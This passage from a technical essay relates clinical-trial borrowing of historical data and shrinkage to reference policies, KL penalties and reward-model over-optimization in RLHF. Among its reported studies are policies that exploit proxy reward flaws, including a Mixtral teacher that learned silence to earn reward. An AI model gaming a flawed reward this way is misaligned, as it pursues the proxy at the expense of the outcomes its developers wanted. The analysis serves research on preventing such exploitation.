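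*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical trial with 150 treated patients and 50 controls, in which individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Historical controls with a mean of 0 supply a prior worth 100 patients. The trial succeeds if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 95 percent. Without borrowing, the type I error rate, which is the probability that the trial succeeds when the treatment is ineffective, is 5 percent. If the statistician counts the historical data in full, this rate depends on the drift, the difference between the true mean of the new controls and the historical mean.

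| Drift | Type I error rate with full borrowing |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 94% |

When the drift is positive, patients in both arms of the new trial do better than the historical controls did. The old data lower the estimate for the control group but not for the treated group, so a useless treatment seems to work. The new controls make up a third of the evidence about the control mean, which is too little to correct the error.

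### Three ways to discount the old data

To compare the safeguards, suppose the old data give a N(0,1) prior for the new control mean, and the new controls give a single observation x with variance 1. Without a safeguard, the estimate is x/2, however far x is from zero.

A power prior weakens the old data by an exponent δ between 0 and 1:

π(θ | old data, δ) ∝ L(θ; old data)^δ π₀(θ),

where L is the likelihood and π₀ is the prior held before the old data. With δ = 0.5, forty old patients carry the weight of twenty. In the example, N(0,1) widens to N(0,2), and the estimate moves a third of the way to zero. The FDA calls this static discounting, because a fixed δ discounts the old data equally whether or not the new data agree with them. A fixed penalty strength β is static in the same sense.

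A commensurate prior adds a parameter, ν, for the disagreement between the old and new means. It treats the new mean as normally distributed around the old mean with standard deviation ν, so the prior for the new mean becomes N(0, 1 + ν²). The observation x then has variance 2 + ν², and a large x is evidence of a large ν. A full analysis gives ν its own prior and averages over it. A shortcut is to use the best-fitting value, ν² = x² − 2, or zero if that is negative. With this shortcut, when x is above √2, the old data move the estimate by 1/x, which shrinks as x grows, much as it does under the James–Stein rule. But ν has to be estimated from a single difference between old and new, so the result of the full analysis depends heavily on the prior for ν.

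A robust mixture combines the informative prior with a vague one. Take the prior 0.9 N(0,1) + 0.1 N(0,100). To update it:

1. Calculate how well each component predicted the observation. With the unknown mean averaged out, the components predict N(0,2) and N(0,101). At x = 5 their densities are 0.00054 and 0.035.
2. Multiply by the prior weights and rescale. The products are 0.00049 and 0.0035, so the informative component keeps a weight of about 0.12. At x = 1 it would have kept 0.98.
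3. Update each component separately. At x = 5 their posterior means are 2.5 and 4.95.
4. Average these with the new weights, which gives about 4.65.

The estimates under each rule are as follows.

| x | N(0,1) alone | Power prior, δ = 0.5 | Commensurate, best-fitting ν | Robust mixture | Mixture weight on N(0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 1.68 | 0.88 |
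| 4 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.75 | 2.86 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 4.80 | 4.65 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 5.83 | 5.91 | 0.01 |

Under the power prior, the old data move the estimate further as the conflict grows, by 2 units at x = 6. Under the mixture prior, they move it by 1.3 units at x = 3 but only 0.09 at x = 6.

The mixture uses x only once, even though x updates both the weights and the components. Each component's posterior is its prior times the likelihood, divided by its marginal likelihood, and its new weight is proportional to its old weight times the same marginal likelihood. When the two are multiplied, the marginal likelihoods cancel, so the likelihood appears only once. The shortcut for the commensurate prior does use x twice, first to choose ν and then to update the mean. Estimating a prior from the data did little harm with 18 batters, because no single player had much influence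 on it, but here the prior is estimated from the same single observation that updates it.

### How vague the vague component should be

If the vague component is too wide, the informative component keeps too much weight. With a variance of 100 million instead of 100 for the vague component, the informative component keeps a weight of 0.99 at x = 5, and the estimate falls back to 2.52. A very wide prior spreads its probability so thinly that it gives any particular observation a lower density than even a plainly wrong prior does. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. A common remedy is to use a vague component that carries as much information as one patient.

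Ratta and colleagues show that the weight and the variance have to be chosen together, since many pairs give practically the same posterior. In the example, a variance of 100 million works about as well as a variance of 100 if the prior weight on the informative component drops from 0.9 to about 0.009. The FDA says a mixture weight can be interpreted as the probability that a data source is applicable. That interpretation makes sense only if the vague component is a realistic forecast of the new controls when the old data do not apply.

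The weight is often chosen by judgement. For a planned trial in progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease, *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* puts half the weight on a vague component because the earlier and later patients differ considerably.

Mixtures protect least against moderate conflict. If the statistician in the hypothetical trial gives equal weights to the historical prior and to a vague one worth a single patient, and the new controls average 0.2, the weight on the historical prior rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Yet a true drift of 0.2 produces a 27 percent error rate under full borrowing. An average of 0.2 is only about 1.2 standard deviations from what the historical prior predicts, so fifty patients are too few to distinguish such a drift from chance. Ratta and colleagues accordingly find inflated error rates at intermediate drifts.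 Schmidli and colleagues suggest an adaptive trial, which assigns more of the remaining patients to the control group if early results conflict with the prior.

Even a vague component pulls the estimate slightly toward its center. Ratta and colleagues prove that when the component carries as much information as one patient, the type I error rate eventually climbs toward 1 as the drift grows. Even that little information moves the mean of 50 controls more than the mean of 150 treated patients. The rate climbs slowly, though, and if the vague priors are centered on the historical mean, it is about 6 percent at a drift of one standard deviation and 20 percent at ten. Moderate drift is therefore the greater practical danger.

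### Several targets at once

*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the two components of a robust mixture as competing models, one for borrowing and one for ignoring history. The same calculation works with any number of competitors. George (1986), in *Minimax Multiple Shrinkage Estimation*, used it for problems in which prior information is vague or points to several targets. His estimator is

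θ̂ = Σ pᵢ θ̂ᵢ, where pᵢ = wᵢ mᵢ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ mⱼ(x).

Here θ̂ᵢ is the estimate that uses target i alone, wᵢ is the prior weight of target i, and mᵢ(x) is the marginal likelihood of the data under the prior centered on target i.

As the number of means grows, the weights quickly come to favor one target strongly. Suppose that the targets are 2 and −2 for every mean, with equal prior weights, and that the true values vary around the right target with variance 1. A single raw estimate of 0.5 favors the target 2 by odds of only 2.7 to 1. Nine raw estimates that average 0.5 favor it by about 8,100 to 1. In *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction*, George, Liang and Xu (2012) compared one target with two in three to nine dimensions, measuring error by KL divergence. Near either target, the estimator with two targets reduced the error by almost as much as one that used only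 the nearer target, a difference they call negligible. If all the targets are far from the truth, shrinking toward them reduces the error very little.

With a suitable prior around each target, the combined estimator also keeps the James–Stein guarantee. George and colleagues show this for priors whose marginal likelihood is superharmonic, meaning its average over any sphere is no greater than its value at the center. A weighted sum of superharmonic functions is also superharmonic, so combining targets preserves the property. But a trial that borrows for one control group estimates only one mean, and the guarantee requires at least three.

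### Whether borrowing can make a trial more powerful

Sponsors borrow earlier data partly to gain power, the probability that the trial detects a treatment that works. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove that strict control of the type I error rate rules out any gain in many standard settings. Their example is a trial that gives a drug to 40 children and tests whether more than 20 percent respond. In an earlier trial of the same drug, 12 of 40 adults responded. Suppose the trial succeeds when the posterior probability that the response rate exceeds 20 percent reaches 95 percent. Including the adult data through a power prior then has these effects:

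| Exponent δ | Responders needed | Type I error rate | Power if 35% of children respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 4.3% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8.8% | 79% |
| 1 | 11 | 16.1% | 88% |

The adult results are fixed before the first child enrolls, so borrowing only lowers the number of responders needed. A sponsor could get the results in the last row by announcing a threshold of 11 and ignoring the adults. Statisticians know the most powerful rule at each error rate for this kind of test, and no use of old data can improve on it. The proof also covers dynamic methods such as the robust mixture.

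In *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, published in November 2026 by the trial-design firm Berry Consultants, Viele accepts the mathematics but questions what a trial should control. He compares the choice to picking an operation for a patient whose subtype is unknown. An operation with death rates of 0.5 percent in one subtype and 4.0 percent in the other may be better or worse than one with 2.5 percent in both, depending on how common each subtype is. Borrowed controls pose a similar choice because they lower the error rate when old and new patients are alike and raise it when they differ in the wrong direction.

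In the trial with 50 controls, if drifts vary as the historical prior implies, with a standard deviation of 0.1, full borrowing gives an average type I error rate of exactly 5 percent and raises the power to detect a benefit of 0.31 from 60 to 85 percent. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the average error rate is about 20 percent. The case for borrowing therefore depends on how well the sponsor can predict the drift before the trial.

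*Bayesian methods* describes the plan for TIGRIS, a trial of the blood-filtering treatment PMX for sepsis. The analysis uses a prior from an earlier trial, EUPHRATES, to gain power, and the planners openly accept that the chance of a false positive will exceed 5 percent if PMX has no effect. A stricter threshold would restore the error rate but cancel the gain in power. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (2022) offers a compromise in which the data determine how much to borrow, but the error rate cannot exceed a preset limit.

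Borrowing has already contributed to an FDA approval. The main analysis of the phase 3 trial of REBYOTA, a microbiota transplant that prevents recurrent *C. difficile* infection, formally included phase 2 data, and the agency approved the product in 2022. In its 2026 draft, the FDA acknowledges that the usual one-sided error limit of 2.5 percent may not suit trials that borrow, but it asks sponsors to fix the rules for selecting sources before they search for them, so that they cannot pick the favorable studies, and to justify the prior's influence, including its effective sample size. The FDA warns that in pediatric trials, undiscounted adult results would often meet the success criteria before any child had taken part. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) likewise tells sponsors that the message goes beyond "Bayes is allowed".

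### Applying these rules to a reference policy

In a trial, the weights depend on how well each prior predicts patients' outcomes, so a vague component can get most of the weight when the informative one predicts badly. The same method can backfire in preference training, where the weights depend on the reward instead of outcomes. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, C exploits a flaw in the reward model. Suppose the reference is 90 percent the safer policy, which gives C a probability of 0.001, and 10 percent a vague policy that gives all three responses equal probability. At β = 0.5, the vague policy's share of the optimum rises from 10 to 82 percent, because it produces C far more often. The expected gold reward falls to −1.52, compared with 0.42 with the safer policy alone. The vague component would protect against a bad reference if the reward were right, but here it weakens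 a good reference's protection against a faulty reward.

Developers who want to weight candidate references by how well they predict therefore need evidence other than the reward they are about to optimize. They could, for example, measure how much probability each candidate gives to held-out good responses that people wrote or chose.

Anyone choosing a reference also needs to track which data they have already used. When Rafailov and colleagues fit the reference to responses from their own training pairs, a trial statistician would say they are counting the same patients twice. The statistician would set some of the pairs aside for choosing the reference.

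## A fixed supervised model as reference, scored by a known reward

Researchers need a second reward, one that training never uses, to judge a reference policy by anything other than the reward that training optimizes. Human ratings could provide it, but tracing a whole curve of over-optimization takes too many of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model in place of people, and the usual SFT model as the reference policy.

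### Measuring over-optimization

The gold reward came from a model with 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses, marked the one with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the result with the gold model.

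They optimized the proxy score with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but it defines a new policy whose KL divergence from the reference is log n − (n − 1)/n. Drawing 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and drawing 60,000 gives 10.

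With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward over the reference closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold very close to the reference.

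Theory suggests a first term proportional to √KL. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the exact optimum π* raises the average reward by s²/β, with a KL divergence from the reference of s²/(2β²) nats. The gain is therefore s√(2 KL). The decline, which b measures, needs a separate explanation.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 responses, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, though, and the proxy's highest-scoring response among 30,000 for this riddle had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

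Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimization. More comparisons also helped, but proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times had no effect, while using four times as many distinct comparisons improved the results substantially.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. The larger model started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Although two sizes are weak evidence, this suggests that a better SFT model raises the initial gold reward without increasing how far the policy can move from that model before training on a given proxy starts to lower the gold reward.

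### What the KL penalty changed

Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much like stopping the run early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

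A possible explanation comes from an idealized model of training in which, without a penalty, each response's log-probability rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. After time t, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(t r), which is π* with β = 1/t. A run without a penalty therefore passes through the optimal policy for every penalty strength, and choosing β amounts to choosing where to stop on a path determined by the reference.

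Every run in the experiment used the SFT model as the reference, so it gives little evidence about the choice of reference. Changing the reference partway through training may matter more, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a higher gold reward with reference resets than with a single stage.

### The same curve without a reward model

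DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a quadratic loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method. Their gold reward was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the summary in the dataset.

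This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the largest models often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO deteriorated least. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so these results don't show which of Gao's two formulas is better.

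The DPO loss uses the reference's probabilities only for responses in the stored pairs. Suppose one person prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and nobody has compared y₃ with anything. If the reference makes y₁ and y₂ equally likely, the loss is lowest for any policy that does the same. Because the loss does not include y₃, a policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99. An explicit KL penalty would be large for the second policy if the reference rarely produced y₃. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

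### How far the data allow a policy to move

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how over-optimization depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). They show that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows like √min(log M, K).

Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer receives M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and starts from a reference whose choices are unrelated to reward. The gain is then at most

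σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof sets one limit for K and another for M. For the first, it uses the standard inequality that the average of any function f under a distribution P is at most KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)]. Let Q be the reference, P the new policy, and f the reward's deviation from its mean, multiplied by a positive number t. The gain is then at most K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K).

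The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM on average are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the others, so choosing one of them yields an average reward. Even if the developer knew the relevant responses' rewards exactly, it could do no better than pick the best of them, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N).

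Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these limits. They rank about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. The policy draws up to e^K of the relevant ones at random and returns the highest-ranked, so it diverges from the reference by at most K nats. For large K and M, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy.

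In the experiments, the gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues sampled responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a released chat model, and trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they applied best-of-n sampling or reweighted the responses by exp(r/β). For each M, they recorded the highest gold reward along the curve, then fitted it as a linear function of √log M, log M, √M or M. Each fit explained the following share of the variance.

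| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly grows far more slowly than √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker, because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and √log M is nearly linear in log M over that range. A statistical test did not distinguish the two with the smallest proxy. With exact labels, it favored √log M for both larger proxies.

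Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget of K ~ log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's information unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization. The fits in the table do not test this rule directly, because they describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs. Best-of-n with 8,192 responses also reaches only 8 nats, and p is hard to measure for a real model. The experiments did not include any reinforcement learning.

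The rule adjusts the shrinkage to the amount of data, which a fixed β does not. If the proxy reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference, a budget of K nats corresponds to β = 1/√(2K). The rule then gives β = 0.28 with pM = 600 and β = 0.20 with pM = 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore reduces β by less than a third, whereas in a linear regression it would divide the prior's weight relative to the data by 500.

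Unlike James and Stein's rule, K ~ log(pM) depends only on the number of comparisons, not on what the data look like. It gives the same budget however careful the annotators were and however good the reference was.

### A proxy that is right on average

The upper bound levels off when K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), but it doesn't fall. To see where the decline in Gao's curves comes from, it helps to look at the proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof. It gives each response y the posterior mean of its gold reward R(y), given the comparisons:

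r̂(y) = E[R(y) | comparisons].

They prove that this proxy correctly predicts the average gold reward of every policy that has no information about the rewards beyond the comparisons. Given the comparisons, the policy's probabilities π(y) are fixed and the expected gold reward of each response is r̂(y), so the policy's expected gold reward is Σ π(y) r̂(y), which is its expected proxy reward. This holds even for a policy that always picks the response with the highest proxy reward. For the same reason, selecting the leading batter did not bias his posterior mean.

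Lowering β never reduces the expected proxy reward, so when the proxy is the posterior mean, it cannot reduce the expected gold reward either. If over-optimization occurs on average, that is a sign that the proxy is not the posterior mean, because the rewards were shrunk incorrectly or not at all.

As with the batters, the guarantee requires the right prior, but here it also requires the right model of the labels. If annotators systematically prefer long answers and the model ignores this, even a carefully computed posterior mean will overestimate the value of length. The experiments did not test the lemma, because their proxies were ordinary reward models fitted with the logistic loss.

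Gao and colleagues had already derived a special case, in which the gold reward X is normal and the proxy adds independent normal noise Z with mean zero. A response's expected gold reward, given its proxy score, is then the mean plus a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the proxy score's distance from the mean. This is the same formula as for the batting averages.

Here every response's score shrinks by the same fraction, so the ranking stays the same and the gold reward should rise whenever the proxy does. Gao and colleagues point out that this is inconsistent with their curves, in which the gold reward falls. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If the proxy's errors are larger on those responses, the correct fraction of their scores to keep is smaller, and shrinkage can change the ranking, as it did for two of the cities in the toxoplasmosis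 study.

### Shrinking the reward or the policy

Shrinking all rewards toward their mean by the same fraction has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty. If every score keeps a fraction c of its distance from the mean, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(c r/β), which is also the optimum for the raw scores with a penalty strength of β/c. Correcting the reward can therefore achieve more than changing the penalty only if it shrinks the scores of different responses by different fractions.

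The earlier three-response example shows the difference. With the original reference and gold rewards (0, 1 and −2 for A, B and C), the trained policy's expected gold reward depends on the proxy scores as follows.

| Proxy scores of A, B and C | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 (uncorrected) | 0.23 | −0.86 | −2.00 |
| 0, 0.5, 1.5 (all halved) | 0.32 | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| 0, 1, 1.2 (only C corrected) | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
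| 0, 1, 0 (C corrected further) | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Halving every score only delays the collapse. Reducing C's score to 0 prevents it, even though 0 is still too high, because C no longer outranks B. With a score of 1.2, C still ranks slightly above B, so the gold reward eventually falls as β approaches zero. A developer who can only partly correct the reward still needs the penalty.

Standard reward models lack such a correction because developers fit them by maximum likelihood. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first with the second, but only one of the first with the third. The third response wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood scores it infinitely far above the first, and no finite β can stop the policy from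 choosing it. With independent standard normal priors on the three rewards, the posterior mean would put the third response ahead of the first by only about 0.2.

Their remedy is to replace every label, after each pass through the data, with a weighted average of its old value and the reward model's current prediction. Scores for frequently compared responses move quickly toward what the data support. The labels of rarely compared pairs drift to one half before the scores have moved much, so those scores stay near their starting values. The method thus shrinks scores toward the initial reward model, more strongly where data are scarce. In their tests with a 6-billion-parameter gold model, the gold reward kept rising under this method but fell within a few thousand steps under maximum likelihood.

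However, training has to stop early, because the idealized algorithm comes to rest only when both responses in a pair have the same score. Zhu and colleagues also explain why developers often get good results from reward models trained for a single pass over the data. After one gradient step from equal scores, a response's score depends on its wins minus its losses, so the score of a response with few comparisons cannot change much.

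Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, directly compared correcting the reward with adding a KL penalty. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then used a cautious score, either the lowest of the five scores or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. They made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among annotators. With PPO and a single reward model, preventing over-optimization required a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the final gold reward. With either cautious score, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the gold reward. Without any penalty, the cautious scores reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it.

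The plain mean of the five scores did worse, and best-of-n sampling over-optimized it when the labels were noisy. Averaging five maximum-likelihood fits isn't the same as taking a posterior mean. All five models are trained on the same wrong labels, so they can give similar scores that nothing in the data justifies.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious score from a distribution over possible rewards. An adversary may replace that distribution with a worse one, subject to a KL penalty weighted by a number c. The resulting score is −c log E[exp(−r/c)]. If the reward is normal with mean μ and variance v, this equals μ − v/(2c). As c grows, the score approaches the mean, and as c approaches zero, it approaches the lowest possible reward. By the lemma of Aouad and colleagues, a correct posterior mean predicts the average gold reward without any such deduction,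 so the deduction's purpose is to protect against a wrong posterior.

The KL penalty may be unnecessary if the reward is cautious enough. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO needed no penalty with a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic, but did much better with one when using the ordinary proxy. That improvement is compatible with what Gao and colleagues found, because a penalty that works like early stopping improves the final policy even if it doesn't raise the best gold reward reached during training.

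### When errors have heavy tails

The bound of σ√(2K) holds only when extreme rewards are very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show what can happen when extreme rewards are more common. They write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error and ask whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0.

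If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Such a policy can be built by raising the probability that the reward exceeds a high threshold t to c/t. This raises the average reward by roughly c or more, and the divergence is about c/t times the log of the factor by which the probability increased. With c fixed, the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

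Suppose the reference produces a reward above t with probability t⁻³, so that one response in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy that exceeds 10,000 once in a thousand responses can gain at least 10 in average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the reference. If rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence would raise the average by at most 0.2.

When the gold reward is light-tailed, a divergence this small can hardly change its average, so the policy has a huge proxy reward but is no better than the reference. In the formula for π*, the constant Z(x) is infinite for every β, so no optimum exists.

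Light-tailed errors that are independent of the gold reward, by contrast, waste some of the KL budget but never cause over-optimization. The factor exp((gold + error)/β) splits into the product of exp(gold/β) and exp(error/β), so training selects for gold reward as if the error did not exist. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors, the average gold reward grows without bound as β approaches zero if the gold reward has no upper limit.

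Real reward models don't fit neatly into either case. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts with two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed, although one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence they found in 1 percent of its responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

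If errors are light-tailed and Gao's curves still fall, the errors probably depend on the gold reward. In one of their examples, scores are exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones, with errors that average zero. An extreme score then almost always belongs to a mediocre response. This is another reason to shrink some responses more than others.

Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies with a small divergence exist, but they note that training may not find them. They also note that a bounded reward removes the problem, though it can also remove the incentive to pursue large real gains or avoid large real losses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead changes the penalty to a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order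 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio between new and old probabilities, which comes to 13.8 nats instead of 0.02. The paper proves that such a penalty keeps the proxy reward bounded for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones but not power laws such as t⁻³.

### When the reference is only an imitation

An SFT model is an estimate of how its human demonstrators would respond. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to the estimate does not guarantee staying close to those people. Supervised training makes KL(people‖imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(policy‖imitator) small. Neither limits KL(policy‖people), which is infinite if the policy sometimes does what the people never would. An imitator trained on limited data has to give such behavior some probability, because the data cannot rule it out.

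Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Any program that explains the data has a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then maximizes reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant is longer by only a small number of bits, Δ. Its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original, and the demonstrations cannot lower this ratio because both programs predict them equally well. After the event, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximizing behavior a probability of at least 2^−Δ.

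A policy can adopt that behavior permanently with a total KL divergence from the reference of about 0.7Δ nats. More demonstrations hardly help, because the difficulty of describing the simplest event that has not yet happened grows with them more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem also assumes a very capable optimizer, and it is alarming only if near-maximal reward is harmful. Because no language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly released base model. The model served as the reference policy for a teacher and also played a student, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. After failing to find a constant per-token penalty that worked, they limited the total divergence to 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation.

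With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which the model readily continued the pattern. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained base model the better teacher in 89 percent of comparisons. With 10 nats the teacher was silent less often, but the base model still won 85 percent of the comparisons.

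A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the reference produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers keep answering with silence even that often, so the policy is probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make silence any rarer, so a small average KL divergence per token is poor reassurance. Silence is simple regardless of whether it is optimal, and the experiment did not confirm the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple because it is optimal.

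They propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator assigns. If the true demonstrator is among those models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so a limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. The method is similar to that of Coste and colleagues, who took the lowest of several rewards rather than of several reference probabilities.

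The lowest probabilities add up to less than one wherever the models disagree, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a few separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might overlook the same possibility.

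## A reference estimated from many tasks

Gao and colleagues fixed their reference policy before training, as a statistician might pick a target batting average in advance. Efron and Morris instead estimated their target from all 18 players. Estimating a reference policy this way requires several related tasks whose solutions have something in common. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) did this for agents that learned several mazes or games at once.

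### Distral

Distral trains one policy πᵢ for each of n tasks, along with a shared policy π₀ that serves as the reference for all of them. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, it maximizes

Σᵢ (E[rᵢ] − β KL(πᵢ‖π₀) + c H(πᵢ)).

Here rᵢ is the reward in task i, and H(πᵢ) is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more actions. The simplest version alternates between two steps:

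1. Hold π₀ fixed and train each πᵢ on its own task, with the penalty toward π₀.
2. Hold the task policies fixed and fit π₀ to the actions they take, by maximum likelihood. Researchers call this kind of imitation distillation.

In their larger experiments, Teh and colleagues updated all the policies at once by gradient ascent. In some versions, each task policy added a learned correction to the shared network's output, so whatever the shared policy learned was immediately available in every task.

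The first test of Distral used a grid with two rooms joined by a corridor, where each task had a different goal. The shared policy learned to keep moving in the same direction along the corridor, and the agent learned much faster than one that trained a separate policy for each task. Harder tests compared Distral with A3C, a standard algorithm at the time, on eight 3D mazes, four navigation tasks and eight games of laser tag. In the mazes and the navigation tasks, Distral reached higher final scores, and more of its runs succeeded across different settings.

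On the laser tag games, which differed most from one another, the best version of A3C was the one trained separately on each game, and Distral was not significantly better. As in the Clemente example, pooling helps less when the pooled cases are not alike. The experiments provide little evidence about over-optimization, because the reward was the game score and Teh and colleagues used no second reward to check it.

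### The best shared reference

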